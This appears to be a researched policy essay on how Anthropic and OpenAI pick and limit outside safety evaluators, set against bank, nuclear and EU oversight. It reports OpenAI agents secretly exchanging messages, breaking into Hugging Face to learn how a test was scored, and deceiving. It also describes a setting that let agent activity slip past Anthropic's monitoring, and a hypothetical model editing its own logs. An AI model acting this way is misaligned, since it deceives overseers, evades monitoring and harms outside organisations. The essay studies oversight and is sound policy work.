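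Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and argued that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client. METR's record partly answers this objection by showing that it does not only want to please Anthropic. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR made public. In May it criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports. However, auditors have rules about personal ties partly because a friendly auditor may leave something unchecked, and published criticism can't prove that METR never did this.

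### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In its largest published work at Anthropic, METR examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research and development. If AI systems help build better AI systems, their capabilities could improve faster than a developer can make them safe.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR called its access to this kind of data "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic also supplied forecasts of how a future model would perform.

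The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier growth rate. A ratio of 1 would mean no acceleration.

| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
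| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

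Inside access affected the estimate, since adding the scores of recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

The published numbers are still very uncertain. Using different reasonable analyses of the same scores, METR got both an acceleration of 1.1, which would hardly matter, and one of 2.9, which would be alarming. Press coverage left out some of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) stated that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". But METR's judgment covered only well-specified tasks, and it compared the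 current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

### What Anthropic redacted

The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* omits much of METR's reasoning. According to the report's opening statement on redactions, Anthropic could remove "any non-public information", and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

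A right to redact any non-public information is much broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October. METR began the assessment two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. The next few reports should show whether the October terms make a difference.

In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information, and it disclosed both. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

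Suppose METR saw an internal chart showing that a new training method had halved the cost of building a model. Anthropic could remove the chart and the description of the method from METR's report. METR could still report its conclusion about the pace of research and tell readers that it rested partly on evidence they could not see. But readers could not check whether METR had misread the chart.

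According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, that would prevent AI from speeding up research further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. This leaves a gap in the report, because the analysis would be among its most useful parts for anyone trying to predict the next year.

METR reported that Anthropic redacted confidential details to avoid speeding up other AI developers. This reason is credible. Data on which training methods work and how much computing power goes into each would help competitors move faster, which is dangerous if rapid progress is dangerous. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Overseers of intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with refusals justified on security grounds. METR can judge better than an outsider because it saw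 the material before Anthropic removed it.

Mowshowitz inferred that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. METR did find the redacted evidence more informative, but it also wrote that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. So the full report might leave a reader nearly as uncertain as the public one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

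Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR was studying whether those agents might escape their developers' control. In the November assessment, it examined how quickly one company was building better models, which is much closer to that company's trade secrets. Two reports are a small sample, but they suggest that redactions will grow as evaluators get nearer to the research.

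### What the August risk report left out

METR's access also let it check a claim Anthropic had already made publicly. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its models, and METR receives less redacted versions.

Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models were producing a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace.

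The private version was less certain, as Brinsa (2026) recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

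The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." In November, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

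Anthropic's August statement may have been literally true. If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes the research about 1.8 times as fast, so METR's October estimates are compatible with a factor below two. But a reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when the company privately thought it might be above it.

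Senate aides found a similar discrepancy when they compared the CIA's cables with Michael Hayden's testimony. The one at Anthropic was far smaller, and the company itself supplied the document that revealed it. METR took nearly three months to publish the correction, and it has no power to make Anthropic act on it.

METR had less access when it reviewed the previous risk report, from February, and its criticism was of a different kind. It had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its list of the evidence. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. In particular, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. A careful outsider could have made some of these criticisms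 from the public text, but calculating the 1.97 required Anthropic's private figures.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

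There are good reasons to give evaluators different access. A biologist testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen has no obvious need for data on training costs, and each extra person who sees that data could leak it. The narrower publishing rights are harder to justify on those grounds. An evaluator that sees fewer secrets can reveal fewer, so its publications should need less supervision, unless they cover dangerous information such as details about pathogens.

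Having several evaluators could make Anthropic less dependent on METR's judgment, but only if they can examine some of the same things. If METR alone sees the data on research speed, nobody else outside the company can tell whether METR has misread it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Another group can repeat a test that METR describes in full, but not an analysis of redacted data.

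### Overseers inside Anthropic

Some of the people who check Anthropic's work are its own employees. Its risk assessment team examines the models, and Anthropic also had the February risk report reviewed internally, as shown by the draft METR received in its earlier review. These employees may know more than any outsider, but they work for the company whose claims they are checking. Giving METR the internal reviewers' draft was a useful safeguard because METR could see whether they had raised doubts that the final report ignored.

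Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The Trust may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its own assessment.

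Anthropic's managers would find it harder to turn down a request from the Trust than one from METR, because the trustees have a say in who sits on the board. But the trustees need to know when a review is worth requesting. Trustees who read only the public version in August would have had little reason to ask for a second opinion, because it stated that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. The private version included an admission that the speedup might already be more than twofold, which would have given them a reason to ask.

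## OpenAI's restricted projects, assessors and dismissals

OpenAI limits what its employees may know about sensitive projects, so its safety staff can know as little about them as outsiders do. In November 2026 it agreed to let four outside organizations examine parts of its research. Five weeks earlier it had announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR.

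### Information tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting", which meant that only employees admitted to a sensitive project's "tent" could discuss the project. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, staff had to check that a colleague was in the tent before talking about the model in shared office space. Being admitted to a tent is a lot like being read in to a special access program.

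The reason was fear of espionage. According to the newspaper, OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of its models. Tenting could not have prevented that, since anyone who uses a product can collect its outputs. It is a better defense against the theft of research ideas, because it reduces the number of employees who know a new training method and could take it to a competitor.

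Tenting also keeps out people who might object. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but its written reasoning harder to follow. Researchers who monitor models by reading that reasoning would want to know early, while the team could still change its approach. If none of them has access to the project, they may not find out until the model is nearly finished.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any rule on who admits people to a tent, or on whether each tent must include someone responsible for safety. Some safety staff need access to do their jobs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The framework also covers models used only inside the company, according to Not For Private Gain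 (2026), a coalition that has criticized OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The Safety Advisory Group should therefore learn about a powerful model at some point before the public does, but no public document requires OpenAI to tell it about a research project from the start.

### What the board hears

The board has the strongest claim to know about restricted work because it is supposed to supervise the company's executives. Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner and other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board.

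Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied that the company was disappointed Toner kept revisiting these issues. He cited a law firm's review, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman said that he disagreed with her recollection and that the board had discussed the company's release plans.

Taylor's answer was about why the directors dismissed Altman, so it did not contradict what Toner said about ChatGPT. Altman's answer was more relevant, but a board can discuss release plans in general without being told that a particular product is coming out that month. The company's best excuse is that it saw ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, based on a model that developers could already use, and hardly anyone expected it to matter so much. If so, the managers who decided what to tell the board may have made an honest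 mistake, which is a reason for directors not to rely on managers' judgment about what they need to hear.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. It can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, whereas Congress has no comparable power to veto a covert action.

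The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its questions had held up other models "many times". He said there had been no pushback.

It is much less clear how much the committee can find out by itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full time. This is weak evidence that nobody does, since OpenAI has said little about the committee's resources. But without staff, the directors would be like a senator without a cleared aide, able to ask for a document only if someone had mentioned it to them.

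Kolter was also the only member of the Foundation's board who did not sit on the company's board. The 2025 agreements required a second such director within a year, and OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. It has also not published the contract language defining the "safety and security" decisions that the committee can control. A narrow definition might exclude an early research project.

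As early as May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but nobody understood how serious this was. In July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

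### METR's investigation of the break-in

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI originally planned two days but invited them back twice because the initial data had gaps.

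The investigators could talk to staff, and they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted.

These terms were better than the ones METR had accepted two months earlier, in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR disclosed at the time that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval" of what METR published.

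The main limit was on what the investigators could ask. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher's own summary, lists what the agreement excluded:

- the agents' unsanctioned communication during training, which had begun in May
- their compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
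- how much damage the security breach did
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident

Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had chosen. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it came out, so they could not check it.

As a result, the investigators could explain the agents' conduct much better than the company's. On June 27 OpenAI's own responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. That was ten days before the period under investigation began. On July 7 the company resumed the evaluations, three days after the agents had crashed one of its servers. That decision fell within the period, but the investigators' task was to study the agents rather than management. The public has to rely on OpenAI to explain either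 decision.

The investigators also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. This prevented anyone from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances, though it is understandable that a company would lock up a model that had just taken part in a break-in. Because there was too much material to read in six days, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that model had played a small part in the attack. They reported that one of the AI-written analyses described an agent's deception in misleadingly mild terms.

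The investigation's narrow scope had some advantages. METR and Redwood published a detailed report about six weeks after the attack, and it corrected the common assumption that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. Greenblatt called OpenAI's cooperation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI did set a good precedent by giving outsiders raw evidence, but it set a poor one by deciding which of its own actions they could examine.

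### The four assessors

After details of the break-in emerged, Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On November 16 the company announced its first agreements, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreed subjects, several of them quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are:

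| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful results), including failures its own tests may have missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating to obtain rewards |
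| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models for misbehavior.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and its access includes unreleased models, training data and records of behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and plans a fuller assessment in 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These assessors can request more access than the agreement provides, and OpenAI decides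 whether to grant it.

Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this doesn't get Transluce the missing material, but it makes refusing more embarrassing for OpenAI. Members of Congress can rarely do the same, because the existence of the document they want may be secret.

Goodfire, by contrast, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly counts as oversight.

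### What the assessors may publish

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's tests are inadequate, which the public could not exploit and might want to know before the next model comes out.

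Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request that confidential evidence be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. As with METR's report on Anthropic, readers may therefore learn that important evidence is missing without being able to judge it.

Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Most of the activity in the July break-in came from an internal model. If Transluce found that another internal model was prone to similar behavior, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

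It could also tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the directors, who can halt a release, get information that did not come from the company's managers.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

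The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. But it is most restrictive when an employee knows something undocumented, such as what a manager said in a meeting. Apollo would then probably need OpenAI's help to publish a fact that OpenAI might prefer to keep quiet.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. "Imagine being an 'employee'" under those conditions, she said. Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo later agreed to less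 access than that.

In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo and METR do seem to have that access in the areas they are examining. But Altman promised more in September, and METR's staff at Anthropic already have wider access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he concluded, it seems rightly, that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

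### The three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

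The three had written to OpenAI's safety oversight groups with their own account. They feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

Korbak wrote in a separate post that the reason OpenAI gave for firing him was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

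OpenAI has not published its investigation or said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. It is also not public whether METR received anything it was not supposed to see, whether the researchers had any warning, or exactly what Wang was accused of. Without these facts, an outsider cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair.

Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be true. Suppose OpenAI had agreed to show METR one set of records, and a researcher mentioned another set because he thought METR would misunderstand the first without it. OpenAI could accurately say that he had disclosed sensitive information without permission, while he could accurately say that he was fired for helping METR do its job. There is no public evidence that this happened.

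OpenAI has a good argument for enforcing its rules even against people with good motives. A secret training method could speed up a competitor whether an employee sells it or shares it out of concern for safety. A company that can't control what its staff tell an evaluator might also admit fewer evaluators. But the argument depends on the rules being clear. If Korbak's job was to talk to METR, he needed to know in advance which subjects were off limits, and his statement suggests he still didn't know after he was fired.

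### Why discipline matters as much as access

An evaluator with broad access still has to know where to look. If a colleague of the engineers who ran a training run had moved the most worrying transcripts to a separate folder, perhaps for an innocent reason, METR could read everything it was given without noticing they were missing. An engineer could solve the problem by mentioning the folder. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of such conversations.

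An engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to make the remark. This could happen without OpenAI intending it or refusing METR anything, and nobody outside would notice. Transluce can publish a list of the requests that OpenAI turned down, but no evaluator can list what employees decided not to mention. The power to punish insiders can therefore limit an overseer as much as the power to refuse access, and it leaves less evidence.

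Apollo's terms could make the problem worse. An employee who is not on the approved list must expect OpenAI to find out about the approach before any substantive conversation takes place. Employees with something embarrassing to report will probably mind this, even if those with routine information do not.

OpenAI's written policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation, provides an anonymous reporting line and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies. The January 2026 version also covers AI safety concerns. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, has called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a leading AI company. But METR is not a government agency, so the right to report to agencies does not obviously protect an employee who tells METR more than OpenAI permits. The intelligence employee who complained about Tulsi Gabbard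 had a statutory right to reach Congress, but could make little use of it without Gabbard's instructions on how to proceed.

In the October dismissals, OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated whether the researchers had broken them and decided the penalty. The Safety and Security Committee could in principle have looked at the evidence and told the public whether the dismissals were connected to METR's work, but there is no public sign that it did.

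## What follows when an AI developer chooses its overseers, and the alternatives

The CIA can limit what senators see, but it cannot choose which senators oversee it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the organizations that now examine their work and can decline to invite them back. This affects how much a favorable report should reassure anyone. Banking, nuclear power and European AI law offer other ways to choose an overseer.

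### The argument

1. An evaluator can report only on what the developer shows it or what it manages to find.
2. A developer that chooses its evaluators can favor agreeable ones, keep them away from the projects that matter most, and end their access after criticism.
3. Developers sometimes have reasons to do this, because a bad finding can delay a release, lose customers or lead to a lawsuit.
4. People who read the evaluator's report usually can't tell whether the developer has done it.
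5. So a clean report, meaning one that finds no serious problem, is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

How much weaker a clean report becomes depends on how often developers would hide a problem. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem, and evaluators with full access find 16 of them and never raise a false alarm. Of the 84 clean reports, 4 are wrong, so a developer with a clean report has about a 5 percent chance of having a serious problem.

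Now suppose 10 of the 20 developers with a problem keep their evaluator away from it. The evaluators find 8 of the other 10 problems, which leaves 92 clean reports, 12 of them wrong. A clean report still lowers the chance of a problem from 20 percent to 13 percent, but a reader who assumed full access would underestimate that chance by more than half.

A developer's choice of overseer might explain the overseer's praise, but it doesn't explain criticism. Anthropic picked METR, for example, and METR still wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold.

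### How well do the premises hold up?

The first premise is weaker for evaluators who work inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, cites a flaw METR found at Anthropic in March. Changing one setting made the activity of AI agents look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitoring system skipped it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators, by contrast, usually get limited access, information and time, and may therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

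But evaluators can't explore a system they don't have access to. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting evaluators' permissions to the agreed subject and seating them away from unrelated work. They list overheard conversations and informal remarks by employees among the risks to a developer's secrets. These are also some of the best ways for an overseer to discover a project that nobody told it about, so the precautions against leaks make the first premise more accurate.

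One reply to the second premise is that reputation keeps developers honest. If a company hires a pliant evaluator, few people will believe the report. Companies may also compete for trust. Altman's promise to admit evaluators came soon after Amodei's, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support for the idea.

This works only if outsiders can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one, and it may take years or a disaster before they can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even auditors with no financial stake in a company may think that future work or continued access depends on favorable findings. A developer can also choose a strict evaluator but control when the reviews happen. Charnock and colleagues note that if reviews happen only at a developer's request, it may request them when it expects good results.

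The risk of theft is the best reason for keeping evaluators out of some projects. An evaluator who learns how engineers solved a difficult training problem will still know it in their next job. But developers can reduce this risk with company laptops, locked rooms and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor at once. The risk of theft justifies refusing a particular person or keeping data in the building. It is a weaker reason for concealing that a project exists, though a competitor might learn something even from that.

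Nothing public suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has removed an embedded evaluator for criticizing it, but these arrangements are only months old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers more generally risk losing access or facing legal threats when they probe models.

Defenders of the present arrangements can also argue that developers would grant no access at all if they couldn't control it. Companies that accept voluntary reviews risk lawsuits and bad publicity that they could avoid by refusing, so fewer would take part if evaluators demanded too much. Charnock and colleagues even discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication of the findings, provided the public learned that a review had taken place.

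This is a good reason for METR to accept imperfect terms, but it doesn't make the resulting report stronger evidence. The same reason also supports a law that covers every developer, because a company would then lose nothing to its competitors by admitting evaluators. Paying evaluators wouldn't solve the problem either. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the company controls the terms whether it invites evaluators or hires them.

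The fourth premise is the easiest to change. METR's notes on redactions and Transluce's planned list of refusals already help, but an evaluator can't ask for access to a project it doesn't know about, or list it among the refusals.

### One restricted project under three rules

Suppose a developer starts a restricted project in January to train a model that can run long experiments unattended. Forty employees know about it. In March they notice that the model has twice edited the logs of its own actions. They adjust the training, the behavior stops, and they tell nobody outside the project. The developer starts using the model internally in June and releases it in October. The developer's overseers report every quarter, beginning in April.

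Under the first rule, the developer picks the evaluator and gives it the same access as the company's own risk team, which joins the project in May.

Under the second arrangement, the evaluator names its own people, and the developer may object to one of them only for a stated cause, such as a pending job offer from a competitor. The Senate's 2021 change is somewhat similar, because each senator can choose a personal aide for access to the most restricted intelligence, but an executive agency still vets the aide. The arrangement could also require the developer to state a cause for excluding the evaluator from any project.

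Under the third, a public body appoints and vets inspectors, and a law gives them the same access as employees.

| | Developer picks | Evaluator names, developer objects for cause | Public body appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Learns nothing | Learns that one training project is off limits, and why | Learns what the project is for |
| March | Learns nothing | Can ask whether any excluded model has interfered with monitoring | Can find the edited logs |
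| April | Publishes a clean report | Publishes a report that mentions the excluded project | Reports the logs to the public body |
| June | Can test the model, but not for a problem it knows about | Can test the model and ask for the training records it knows it missed | Can check whether the fix still works |

The evaluator the developer picked writes an April report that is accurate about everything it covers but would still give readers the wrong impression. Testing the model in June may not help because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a finished model may show no trace of behavior that was visible during training. The evaluator might never learn about the logs unless one of the forty employees mentions them.

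Letting the evaluator name its own people would not have changed this, because a tougher person with the same permissions would also have known nothing in March. The requirement to state a cause for excluding a project does help, because the evaluator then knows what to ask about. The developer could lie in reply, but that is riskier than saying nothing. The evaluator's right to name its people becomes more useful after April, because the developer can't then object to one of them simply for having criticized it.

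The public inspectors learn the most and learn it earliest, but only if they are already in place. If vetting takes until May, they will have to find the March logs in old records. They also need enough skill to see why two edited log files matter. The public may learn less than under the second rule if the inspection body keeps its reports confidential. With inspectors at every developer, the body would be an attractive target for spies, and its officials could have motives of their own. Gabbard's 37 revocations show that a government can also use control over access in ways that are hard to check.

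### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared Anthropic's arrangement with METR to bank supervision, but bank examiners have much stronger rights. Under section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, appoints examiners with the Treasury Secretary's approval. They examine each national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. According to the text on the Federal Reserve's website, examiners have similar powers over a bank's affiliates, so a bank can't escape scrutiny by moving an activity to a sister company.

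Affiliates must also pay the Comptroller's fees. So an overseer can take money from the company it examines without depending on the company's goodwill, as long as the company can't choose the overseer or withhold the fee. At banks with more than $500 billion in assets, examiners are present continuously. Certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

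Nuclear power is an even closer comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American plants since 1978. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires a plant's operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety rules. Amodei and Altman promised almost the same employee-like access, but a plant operator can't withdraw that access because it comes with the license.

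The regulation also deals with practical ways of obstructing an inspector. The operator must provide a rent-free office where the inspector can talk without being seen or overheard. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC says plant employees can bring safety concerns to the inspectors. OpenAI employees have no such private route to Apollo unless the company has approved them.

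Even a clear legal right of access can lead to disputes. In 1979 an inspector questioned the access procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, and the NRC had to explain where inspectors could go immediately and without an escort.

How much public inspectors do also depends on how much inspection the government wants. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes it expected to cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. It said plants had become safer, which may well justify the cut, but it was also following an executive order and a statute that called for more efficient regulation. Inspectors of AI developers would face similar pressure, probably before anyone had 25 years of safety records to argue from.

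AI is also harder to inspect in some ways. A reactor inspector checks a plant against detailed federal requirements, whereas there is no agreed standard for a safe training run. A law could give AI inspectors the same access as nuclear inspectors, but they would still need to work out what to check.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some of these powers over the most capable AI models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, whom the developer has no right to choose. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

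Its first test came within weeks, when the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. METR and Redwood had no comparable way to obtain more than OpenAI agreed to show them.

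*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The agents escaped during internal tests, so some lawyers argue that such testing is outside the Commission's authority.

The Act's text gives the Commission two possible answers. The stronger one is that the Act requires companies that sell the most capable models to manage serious risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The weaker one is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions". The Act's definition of such testing concerns planned tests outside a simulated environment, and nobody planned for these agents to reach other companies. The duty to manage risks applies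 most clearly to models that a company has released or is about to release, so a model that the company keeps for its own research would be the hardest for the Commission to examine.

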